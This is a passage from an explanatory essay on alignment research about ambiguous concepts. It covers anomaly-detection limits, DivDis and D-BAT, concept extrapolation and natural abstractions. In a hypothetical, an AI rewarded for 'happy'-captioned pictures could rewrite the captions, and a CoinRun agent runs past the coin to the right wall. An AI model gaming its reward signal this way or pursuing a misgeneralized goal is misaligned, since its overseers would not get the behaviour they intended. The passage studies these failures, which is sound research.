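In all three cases, the cubes are the same and the inspector knows their exact distribution. Yet the detector flags the smallest cubes in one case, the largest in another, and has no basis for singling any out in the third.

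Le Lan and Dinh show that one can produce almost any ranking like this. Pick a score s(x) for each point, as long as s is continuous and never gets too close to zero. Then redescribe the data with

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

where p is the original density. The derivative of f is p(x)/s(x), so the new density is p(x) ÷ (p(x)/s(x)), which is s(x).

Holding the overall shape of the data fixed doesn't solve the problem. Many networks do this by learning to map their inputs onto a standard bell curve. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, a redescription can swap the densities of any two points and leave the whole distribution unchanged. They flatten the distribution, rotate a small region by half a turn so that the two points change places, and then undo the flattening.

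The theorem shows that density alone can't determine what is anomalous, much as the ugly duckling theorem showed that logic alone can't determine what is similar. It doesn't show that every description of the data works badly, and nobody chooses a description to fool a detector. But ordinary descriptions also contain choices that the detector's designers didn't make. Le Lan and Dinh mention that manufacturers tuned film and image sensors to perform well on the "Shirley card", a reference portrait for calibrating color.

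A better method divides the density of normal data by the density of some background. Changing how the data is described changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But choosing the background requires guessing how anomalies are distributed.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that plain likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. But whether inputs are uniformly distributed depends on which quantity is used to describe them. If unusual cubes are spread evenly over edge lengths, a detector should flag the small ones, but if they are spread evenly over volumes, it should flag the large ones.

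### A bed in the kitchen

In practice, researchers have mostly asked whether detectors notice changes that people care about. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, distinguish changes of meaning from changes of background, which researchers call semantic shift and covariate shift. A program that recognizes animals should ask for help with an unknown species, which is a semantic shift, and ignore a change of camera, which is a covariate shift.

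The program's job determines which changes belong in which group. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies rooms, but a program that recognizes furniture should just call it a bed. Ahmed and Courville argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is too vague a task until somebody specifies the context.

The standard tests at the time mostly didn't require a detector to recognize what an image showed. They trained a system on one collection of images and checked whether it could flag images from another. Ahmed and Courville tried this with a crude detector that models the colors of individual pixels, not shapes. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored between 96.8 and 99.8 on four of the five tests, and 58.1 on the fifth.

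To make the test about meaning, they then left one of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 out of training and tested whether the detector flagged it. Its average score fell to 11.2, when random guessing would score about 10. The detector could tell two collections of pictures apart, but it could barely notice an unfamiliar kind of object.

A proper image classifier scored 34.9 on the same test when Ahmed and Courville used its low confidence as the warning sign. Training it to predict how far an image had been rotated, as well as what the image showed, raised the score to 40.2. They suggest that the extra task makes the classifier learn more about whole objects. If the only furry animal in the training set is a cat, a classifier can identify cats by their fur alone, and then it will fail to detect that another furry animal is new.

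Better classification doesn't guarantee better detection. Covering part of the middle of each training image increased accuracy from 96.03 to 96.27 percent, but the detection score fell slightly, from 34.9 to 34.4.

### Answering a different question

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that most detectors aren't designed to measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Some flag images that a classifier labels with low confidence, and others flag images whose features are far from those of the training images. But a classifier learns only the features that help it sort familiar images, so it may lack the features needed to distinguish unfamiliar images from them.

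In one of their experiments, a network was trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then tested on dogs. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, which is the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one (chance is 0.5). The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features it computed for the two almost entirely overlapped. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with high confidence.

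Larger networks have similar trouble. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 popular models on three sets of unfamiliar images, with the confidence threshold set so that 95 percent of familiar images passed. On average, 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar images passed too. The largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, failed to flag 56 percent of the images in a set of new object classes.

Adding familiar training data can make a system worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Some detection methods measure how uncertain the system is about which rule is right, much as a KWIK learner checks whether its hypotheses disagree. With unlimited familiar data, that uncertainty disappears, even though the system can still encounter unfamiliar images. In an experiment with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.

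In their most telling experiment, the researchers worked out which features best separated the familiar images from a particular unfamiliar set, then had a distance-based detector ignore the rest. The detector's score rose by more than 10 points on average, but features that helped with one unfamiliar set made it worse on others. Choosing the features required knowing which ones mattered, and the researchers knew this only because they already had the unfamiliar images.

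Designers can also give the system examples of unfamiliar things. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then put bottles and cans in the "something else" group, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice. This resembles the poisoned burrito example, where the system learned to avoid the particular poisons the designers had shown it.

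Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that every new input differs from the old ones and that "we are only concerned with certain key differences." This is almost exactly Soares's worry about wind and brains, although they reached it from experiments with image classifiers. In their example, a collection has 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, and dogs and cats are equally common. Any given dog breed is then about 100 times rarer than any given cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds will classify every dog as unfamiliar. A user who wants to detect other species needs a model that tracks only "dog" and "cat". They write that the definition of unfamiliar is "ultimately user-defined".

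### Red ink and black ink

A classifier's task can also affect which unfamiliar images a detector misses. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using pictures with no ink on the skin, then tested whether detectors would flag pictures with ink marks. One common detector had a 31.5 percent higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which doesn't.

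This is surprising because researchers usually assume that the less an input resembles the training data, the easier it is to flag. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

To check that the color itself was responsible, Anthony and colleagues changed only the color of the charts that appear in some of the pictures. Across seven tests, most of the 40 detectors did noticeably worse when the new object was a different color from what the classifier had to examine.

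Their explanation is that the networks' features already vary a lot with color, and many detectors discount differences in features that vary a lot. This is often sensible, since it keeps a detector from flagging every change in skin tone or lighting, but it can also lead the detector to treat a black ink mark as ordinary color variation. Making the detector ignore the most color-sensitive features reduced the effect for several methods.

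### Should a detector flag a cartoon goldfish?

Recent detectors do better, but their scores depend on which differences they are supposed to flag. *ImageNet-R*, for example, contains drawings, toys and other renditions of familiar kinds of object. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector that should flag these images as unfamiliar. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats them as familiar images that a detector should let through, so a detector with a perfect score on either test would fail the other.

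In the second test, the familiar classes appear in changed styles and the new classes in ordinary photographs. Fourteen existing detectors scored between 49.8 and 69.0, where chance is 50. The new method, which checks how the parts of an object fit together, reached about 80. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also reports results on a "full-spectrum" test, which counts images with changed backgrounds as familiar. Its own method performs comparably to similar ones on that test, and an older method does best.

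*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) examines how well detectors pick out unfamiliar objects when conditions such as weather or lighting change for familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. Some detectors that rely on information about the training data drop to around chance. The proposed method keeps adjusting to the current conditions and scores at least 9 points higher than its rivals. It can adjust because the familiar and unfamiliar images arrive together and undergo the same change.

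Other researchers combine several representations. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measures an image's density in the features of several pre-trained networks and uses the most anomalous result. Designers don't have to predict how unfamiliar images will differ from familiar ones, but at least one network's features must capture the difference.

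Another option is to check whether an unfamiliar input is still suitable for the task. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) found that a classifier could handle some data that differed from its training set, but it has not yet found a geometric sign of this in the network's features. *TASTE* (2026) tested detectors designed with the task in mind and found that their performance still varies a lot with the kind of change in the data.

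A language model can supply some of the missing context. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), a monitor for a self-driving system and a robot arm gives a language model the objects in a scene and asks it to reason about which might confuse the system. The model's descriptions of the anomalies generally agreed with human reasoning. Nobody had to list the possible confusions beforehand, because the model had already learned a good deal about roads and objects from human-written text.

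## Images with two possible meanings: training rival hypotheses

Flagging an image as unfamiliar doesn't show what is uncertain about it. If a system requests a label for a strange photograph and gets "cow", it learns that photograph's label, but not which of its rules was wrong. Another approach is to train several rules to fit the same labels but disagree about new images, so that one answer can eliminate an entire rule. KWIK learning also eliminates hypotheses, but somebody has to specify them first, whereas a neural network can learn a few of its own.

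### A cow in the desert

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background would both label every photograph correctly. An ordinary network tends to learn whichever feature stands out most. Training several networks separately doesn't help much, because they all tend to learn simple rules. But the label of one photograph of a cow in the desert would show which rule is correct.

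The same mistake can happen in medicine. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then do worse on patients who haven't had treatment yet.

As with the tank photographs, the network's uncertainty may not expose the problem. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses a toy example to show that a model can be highly confident about cases it gets wrong if it has learned a misleading feature.

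Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses one network with several outputs, called heads. The heads share the layers that extract features from an image, but each makes its own prediction. They train on two sets of images. On the labeled set, every head should be right. The other set is *unlabeled data*, meaning examples without the correct answers, and on these the heads should differ. Training minimizes

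Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the prediction of head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. L_xent penalizes a head for mistakes on the labeled images. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabeled images, or how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) ⊗ p(ŷⱼ) )

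D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, it compares how often each pair of predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the heads' predictions were unrelated. L_reg keeps each head's overall share of cows and camels near an expected value. Without it, a head could avoid the penalty by classifying every unlabeled image as a camel.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not ensure that two heads rely on different features, because one head could contradict the other on every unlabeled image while using the same feature. The mutual information between their predictions detects this, since each head's prediction could still be predicted from the other's.

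Suppose the unlabeled photographs show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. The labels settle how to classify cows on grass and camels on sand. If a head treats all photographs of one kind alike, it has four rules to choose from:

| Rule | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal | Cow | Camel |
| Go by the background | Camel | Cow |
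| Cow if either clue suggests it | Cow | Cow |
| Cow only if both clues suggest it | Camel | Camel |

Two heads that both classify by the animal have a mutual information of 1 bit. For heads with different rules, it is exactly zero for "animal" and "background", 0.12 bits for "either" and "both", and 0.31 bits for every other pair. The penalty therefore favors one head that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the background, although nobody has told the system that photographs have backgrounds.

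After training, DivDis ranks the unlabeled images by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the few at the top, and the system keeps the head that got the most right. The person can instead look at heat maps showing which parts of an image each head relies on, and pick the head that focuses on the animal. This takes no further labels, but the person must know that the animal is what matters.

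### Four labels against 128

In Waterbirds, a standard test, a network must tell water birds from land birds against backgrounds of water or land. Researchers usually report accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handles worst. Lee and colleagues made the test harder by removing the mismatched images from the training set, so every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land.

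DivDis scored 82.4 percent on this version. Two separately trained networks scored 34.8 percent when combined, and 36.0 percent when the researchers used labels to pick the better one. Asking a person to choose between them didn't help much because neither network had learned a good rule. With 4 labels from the new images, DivDis beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, which includes some exceptions, the result depended on what the researchers knew when they adjusted each method's settings:

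| Method | Settings chosen by worst combination | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% |

To find the worst combination, somebody has to label the backgrounds, which requires knowing that backgrounds are the problem. When nobody supplied that information, DivDis improved on the earlier methods by over 15 points. It did less well on a set of celebrity photographs, where it scored 55.0 percent with or without the information. The best earlier method scored 81.1 percent with it and 40.6 percent without it.

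Many methods still depend on somebody naming the misleading feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, and all but one need a label for that feature on each image. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids this by applying a fixed disturbance to the training images after the network has finished learning. The network still gives most water birds over water the same label because a shared rule covers them. Exceptions to the rule change label far more often because the network had to fit them one by one.

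Giving the exceptions more weight in training raised Kumar's score for the worst combination from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent when people labeled the backgrounds. But the method can't work if the training set contains no exceptions, as when every water bird in it is over water.

### Who chose the unlabeled photographs?

DivDis avoids this by finding the exceptions in the unlabeled data. Too many rules fit the labels for a network to try them all, so Lee and colleagues treat two rules as the same if they make the same predictions on every unlabeled image. They call this a mild additional assumption, and write that the unlabeled set can be seen as specifying the kinds of variation "most important to us".

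Knowledge of what matters enters through the choice of unlabeled images. If the photographs include no cows on sand and no camels on grass, the animal rule and the background rule give the same answers, so the system can't ask which one the user meant. In the harder Waterbirds test, the unlabeled images came from the benchmark's validation set, where birds appear over both backgrounds. The benchmark's designers had mixed birds and backgrounds to test whether a classifier relies on the background instead of the bird.

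An army that used every photograph its soldiers took would have pictures of tanks in all kinds of weather, even if no one suspected that weather was a problem. But the proportions also matter, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They measured the share of unlabeled images on which the misleading rule is right. With cows and camels, the share is 1 if every cow is on grass and every camel on sand, 0.5 if animals and backgrounds are unrelated, and 0 if the backgrounds are swapped.

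DivDis worked best at 0.5, where half the unlabeled photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand. At 0, none do, so the background rule is wrong on every photograph. A head that is independent of that rule still has to agree with it on about half of them, and it gets those wrong. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a rival method, D-BAT, which trains networks one after another and rewards each new one for contradicting the earlier ones on the unlabeled images. D-BAT worked best at 0, where a network that always contradicts the background rule must be classifying by the animal. At 0.5, both rules should give the same answer on half the photographs, so the reward for contradiction pushes the new network toward mistakes.

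Benoit and colleagues tested both methods on images that join a handwritten digit to a picture of a vehicle. In training, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix of unlabeled images that kept or broke this pairing moved away from the one that suited the method. Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabeled data with a suitable mix, or estimating the mix and adjusting the method to it. But the mix is defined by the misleading rule, so anyone collecting such data would already need a good idea of what that rule was.

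More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) is about methods that compare labeled data from several sources, such as different hospitals. If the misleading feature doesn't vary detectably between sources, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A few very different hospitals can be more useful than many similar ones.

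### Why the animal and not the direction it faces?

The table of four rules includes only heads that give all cows on sand the same label, but the loss doesn't require this. With 200 unlabeled photographs, 50 of each kind, the mutual information is zero whenever the two heads disagree about all 100 cows on sand and camels on grass, and each head labels 50 of them as cows. There are about 10^29 ways to choose the 50 for one head. Only one matches the animal rule, and only one matches the background rule. If half of these 100 animals face left, for example, a head could label those as cows and the rest as camels.

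Benoit and colleagues prove that even a long list of very different rules may not include a good one. Suppose four unlabeled photographs all show cows. Six possible rules label two of them as cows and two as camels, and a seventh labels all four as camels. Any two of these seven rules agree on at most two photographs, so they are all quite different, but none gets more than two photographs right. In general, there can be 2n − 1 such rules for n photographs, all no better than a coin flip.

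DivDis works as well as it does because some rules are much easier for networks to learn than others. A network trained on millions of photographs can probably learn to detect a camel more easily than to detect which way an animal faces. This tendency isn't part of the loss, and it varies from one network to another. When Benoit and colleagues tried different network designs and kinds of earlier training, switching from the best choice to the second-best lowered performance by up to 20 percentage points. No single choice was best on both of their datasets.

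Training more heads didn't make up for a worse network. On the harder Waterbirds test, DivDis with its second-best network scored 49.4 percent with two heads and 48.4 percent with five. These scores assume that somebody always picks the best head, so they were low because no head had learned a good enough rule.

The best network also depends on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the labeled images fixed and tried D-BAT with two networks and two specially constructed unlabeled sets:

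| Unlabeled set | Plain network (MLP) | Image network (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| B | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Researchers can find out which combination works by testing each one on labeled images of the new kind. They are then using their knowledge of the right answers to choose a network whose biases suit the task.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) trains networks to make different predictions without using a separate unlabeled set. This saves the work of collecting one, but the training images and the networks' inductive biases then determine which rules the networks learn.

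### When a stopped heart isn't death

Misleading backgrounds are a simple case of a problem that affects many concepts, in which features that used to occur together no longer do. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give the example of death, which people before the 20th century defined as the heart stopping. This was easy to check, and a person whose heart had stopped also never responded again and their brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

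Franklin and colleagues call this *model splintering*. Features that used to occur together stop doing so, and a concept that relied on them no longer clearly applies. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, as doctors did when they redefined death in terms of the brain. Franklin and colleagues argue that all human concepts outside mathematics are bundles of correlated features, so any of them could splinter.

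Armstrong, a co-author, describes a version with photographs in his AXRP interview. Smiling people have "happy" written across their pictures, and people who aren't smiling have "sad". Suppose an AI is rewarded for happy pictures and then gains the ability to change the captions, so it can write "happy" across a picture of somebody who isn't smiling. Its reward could be for smiles or for the word "happy", and it couldn't have learned which from the earlier pictures because the two always appeared together.

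Aligned AI, Armstrong's company, published a benchmark based on such pictures. When the captions stop matching the expressions, the system has to produce both candidate rules, one that classifies by caption and one that classifies by expression. Neither rule is correct in itself, because the designers might have wanted a program that reads captions.

There are more than two candidates, though. "Happy" has five letters and "sad" has three, so a system could sort the pictures by caption length. It could also sort them by whether teeth are visible. Armstrong acknowledges this, calling the count of two "a human judgment of what features are important." His pictures of one digit above another also have more than two candidates.

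His reply is that the unlabeled data, or the AI's model of the world, can show which features come apart. To see how much this helps, cut each digit into a left half and a right half. An image then has four parts, each of which comes from a zero or a one. In the labeled images, all four parts match. The number of remaining rules depends on what the new images look like:

| Unlabeled images | Kinds of image | Rules that fit the labels |
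|---|---|---|
| Every part varies freely | 16 | 16,384 |
| The two halves of each digit match | 4 | 4 |
| The two left halves match, and so do the two right halves | 4 | 4 |

The labels fix the answer for two kinds of image, which leaves 2^14 possible rules when there are 16 kinds and 2^2 when there are four. When each digit stays whole, the four rules include "top digit" and "bottom digit", as a person would expect. When the digits are split down the middle, they include "left side" and "right side" instead. The labels are the same in every case, so the reduction from 2^14 rules to four comes entirely from the unlabeled images, and nobody has said which parts of a digit are important.

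### The coin and the right-hand wall

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tried this on a simple video game. The player starts on the left, avoids monsters and lava, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, so the reward could have been for getting the coin or for going right.

They then moved the coin to random places. A standard agent trained for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a trivial program that always moved right got it in 55.50 percent. In one level, the trained agent went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

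Another agent used ACE, a proprietary algorithm for concept extrapolation. It explored 50 of the new levels for 50 steps each without receiving any reward, then compared what it had seen with the training levels. It produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person chose between them by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each. After more training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. A version that pursued the average of both rewards, without a person's choice, got it in 65.42 percent.

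The person supplied a single bit of information. Choosing among the candidates takes little human input, even if there are many of them. Armstrong regards asking a human as a temporary measure and thinks getting the right candidate onto the list is harder. Benoit and colleagues also consider this the critical step, since human feedback can't select a rule that the system hasn't learned.

But the game made this step easier than usual. The researchers moved the coin because they already knew that agents confused it with the right-hand side. In a less controlled environment, the color of the sky, the monsters and the shape of the ground might change as well.

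Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, return to the case where two features are perfectly correlated in training, which leaves the right generalization "fundamentally underspecified". Their method again learns several concepts, but makes them disagree selectively. In principle, this could avoid some of the problems with DivDis and D-BAT, which each work best with one particular mix of images.

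### Coming apart without mattering

Armstrong's reply is a strong answer to the argument about wind and brains. Of the features its examples leave unsettled, a system can ask only about those that occur together in the examples but separately where it will work, and it can find these without knowing anything about human values. If nobody there stands in a 300-mile-an-hour wind, it doesn't need to ask about such winds.

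But many features that occur together in the training data can stop doing so without it mattering. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, gives the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows longer nearly every day. Each new length is one that no training example has covered. In theory, somebody who has always wanted more money in the bank could want less once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Filan compares this with everyone's consciousness being switched off, which would also be new but would matter enormously.

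Armstrong agrees that splintering happens constantly, and that it is human judgment that makes one of these changes seem obviously more relevant than the other. He suggests several ways for a system to dismiss the blockchain:

- Preferences that reverse at a certain length are more complicated to describe, although he doesn't want to rely on this too heavily.
- Strange possibilities may cancel out. For every rule on which a person starts to want the opposite, there is another on which they want the same thing twice as much.
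- People also have preferences about their own preferences. If you asked them whether they would like their values to reverse when the blockchain got longer, most would say no.

Canceling out works only if the system weights the strange rules suitably. Filan points out that if the system gave "the same as before" and "the opposite" equal weight, the average would be zero and the person would seem to want nothing.

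Asking people about their preferences works better, but it uses information about human values. Armstrong accepts this and notes that programmers often add such information without realizing it. For example, programmers who write a filter that treats list articles as likely clickbait have made a value judgment, because clickbait attracts people's attention in a way that isn't good for them.

This still needs far less information than a complete account of human values. A single rule that values don't reverse without a reason would cover the blockchain, the date and the number of leaves on a tree. But to apply that rule, a system must already treat the loss of consciousness as a possible reason for people to value something differently, and must not treat another block in the chain as one.

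Features can also matter separately even when the data never shows one without the other. Ordinary burrito photographs are unlikely to include a burrito containing ricin, and ordinary footage of people doesn't show cryonically suspended brains. Armstrong would let the system use its model of the world as well, and a good model could predict what would happen if a burrito contained ricin. But it could equally predict what would happen if the burrito were on a blue plate, had a different cook or were on the Moon. The photographs limited the questions because they showed only some of the possible combinations of features. A model that can simulate nearly all of them doesn't provide that limit, so the system again needs some other way to decide which differences to ask about.

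A language model could help with this. *UNMASK* (2026) gives the model a set of texts without their labels and has it suggest surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. These suggestions are a first guess about which features shouldn't matter, based on what the model learned from human writing.

*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) divides the remaining research into three parts. The first is getting an AI to recognize when its situation has become unfamiliar in a way that is relevant to human values.

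## Giving the learner human-like categories

An AI that divided up the world as people do might find the same differences important, and would then ask about brains before wind. When Soares suggested studying how people learn concepts, he cited a 2011 article by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues, and forthcoming work by Kaj Sotala.

### Three horses

Tenenbaum and colleagues ask why a child who hears the word "horse" for three different kinds of horse applies it to all horses and nothing else. The word could also mean "animal", or "any horse except a Clydesdale". They answer that if "horse" meant "animal", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples were horses. They add that people expect common words to refer to coherent, distinctive categories, and "any horse except a Clydesdale" isn't one.

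To see how the two parts combine, suppose that one animal in 100 is a horse and one horse in 20 is a Clydesdale. The child sees three horses picked at random, none of them a Clydesdale. The prior is how plausible each meaning was beforehand, relative to "horse":

| Meaning | Chance of three such examples | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Horse except Clydesdales | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
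| Animal | 0.0000009 | 1 | 0.0000009 |

Only "horse" does well on both counts. The child can call a Clydesdale a horse without asking anyone.

The same reasoning would help with Soares's puppets. Suppose one smiling, human-shaped thing in 10,000 is a puppet, and the programmers' 1,000 examples happen to include none. "Smiling human-shaped thing" explains the examples about 90 percent as well as "smiling person" does. Both are everyday categories, so their priors are also close, and the system should ask which one is meant. "Smiling person, except in a 300-mile-an-hour wind" has such a low prior that the system can ignore it.

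This works only because somebody gave the strange rules a low prior. A machine could get such a prior from the structure of the world, if the world has natural categories that any good learner would find. Or it could get the prior from people, by learning which things they consider similar.

### The temperature of a gas

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, that many different kinds of mind in the same environment will end up with roughly the same concepts. Part of the evidence comes from babies. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear the word.

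Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which one mind's concept must also be available to another. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it differently. A *latent* is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses in its explanation. If Λ is a latent and X₁ and X₂ are two parts of what the agents observe, then Λ is a *natural latent* when it meets two conditions:

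- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, one part gives you no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is the remaining uncertainty and ε is small. You can work out Λ almost exactly from either part alone.

For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the detailed states of two well-separated regions in a tank of gas that has settled to an even temperature. The temperature is redundant because you can find it from the molecules in either region. It also mediates because, once you know it, you learn nothing more about the molecules in one region from the exact motion of those in the other.

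Now suppose Bob has never heard of temperature. He must still explain why molecules on the right tend to be fast when those on the left are, so he needs some latent that mediates between the two regions. That latent must capture everything the regions have in common, including the temperature, so it determines the temperature whatever else it contains.

The converse also holds under these assumptions, so only natural latents are guaranteed to translate. Bob could use the complete state of either the left or the right region as his latent. Alice can therefore be sure that her latent is a function of his only if hers can be worked out from each region alone, which is the redundancy condition.

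A variable can meet one condition without the other. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, finds the median result, and then does the same again. The coin's bias mediates between the two batches, but she can't recover it exactly from either. The median is nearly redundant, since the two batches will have the same median in about 98 percent of cases if every bias is equally likely. But it doesn't mediate between the batches, because it leaves out how strongly the coin favors one side, which affects both. The theorem still applies, so the bias almost determines the median.

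Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist. Two sisters' heights are correlated, for example, but you can't infer their shared genes and childhood diet from one sister's height. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide their observations into parts.

### Wind is natural too

If a system has to ask good questions, limiting its vocabulary to natural latents would help with the problem that Watanabe and Goodman raised. Logic gives no reason to prefer "has a brain" to "has a brain or is in the wind, but not both". But the second property isn't redundant across the parts of an ordinary scene, since you can't work it out from the trees alone or from the person's conversation alone. A learner that kept to natural latents would therefore leave it out.

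However, wind is itself an excellent natural latent. You can estimate its speed from any one of several trees, and once you know the speed, looking at one tree tells you little more about another. A system with perfectly natural concepts could therefore still begin by asking about wind. The hypothesis would give the system a sensible list of features but wouldn't rank them by importance.

Some of the categories people care about may not be on that list. MinibearRex's *Seq Rerun Unnatural Categories* summarizes a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky argues that people draw certain boundaries mainly because of what matters to them. One example is whether Terri Schiavo was "alive". She was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over her feeding tube. Doctors could measure her heartbeat and brain activity, but those measurements didn't settle the argument.

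Readers of the essay *Unnatural Categories* had similar trouble defining "poison". One pointed out that a definition covering anything that kills by disrupting metabolism would include water, and others replied that whether a substance is a poison depends on the dose. A natural latent may separate two chemicals without determining the dose at which a person would call one of them a poison.

A supporter of natural abstractions could reply that the system only needs to learn the underlying features, such as heartbeat, brain activity and the chance of recovery, and doesn't need to find these boundaries. When a patient has some of these features and lacks others, the system can ask which ones count.

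A comment on *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* describes how ambiguous cases arise. Suppose "tree" is a natural category, and someone breeds new species that all lie toward one edge of it. The old concept no longer captures everything the new trees have in common, and people have to debate whether they count as trees. A system could ask people whenever an old concept fails in this way, without knowing the answer. That would include a frozen brain, but also a new breed of dog.

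### Do models end up with the same categories?

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence from neural networks. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and you can compare two networks by checking whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks are becoming more alike in this respect, even when some learn from images and others from text. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

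This would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, but several papers from 2026 found weaknesses in the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score as more similar just because they are larger. Representing each input with a longer list of numbers produces more accidental similarity. Networks with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match.

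To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions many times and measured how much similarity remained by chance. The correction lowered the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation for a measure of nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, though not on how far apart the neighbors are.

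Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how much even the neighbors show. The original study had only 1,024 pictures with captions. In so small a collection, two models may pick the same neighbor for a photo of a car because there is only one other car. Koepke and colleagues took the ten nearest neighbors of each picture according to an image model, and of its caption according to a language model, and measured the overlap:

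| Size of collection | Overlap among ten nearest neighbors |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% |
| 15 million | 0.8% |

With a larger collection to choose from, the image model might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both are reasonable neighbors. Two image models, however, continued to agree as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

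*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the fall at least partly to the method. A picture's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a collection of millions than in a collection of a thousand, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. That is a fair point about whether the models are converging, but a system that flags ambiguous cases has to pass the stricter kind of test, because a good burrito and a poisoned one belong to the same broad category.

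Some of the similarity may have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similarity of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between models with random weights. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity came from their shared design.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similar internal structure doesn't establish that two models represent the same thing. They may have learned the same misleading correlation. Two networks that both recognize cows by the grass around them would agree closely, and both would be wrong about a cow in the desert.

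There is decent evidence that different models find some of the same broad categories, but much weaker evidence that they find the same fine distinctions. Even where models agree with each other, they may not agree with people.

### The starfish, the fox and the cat

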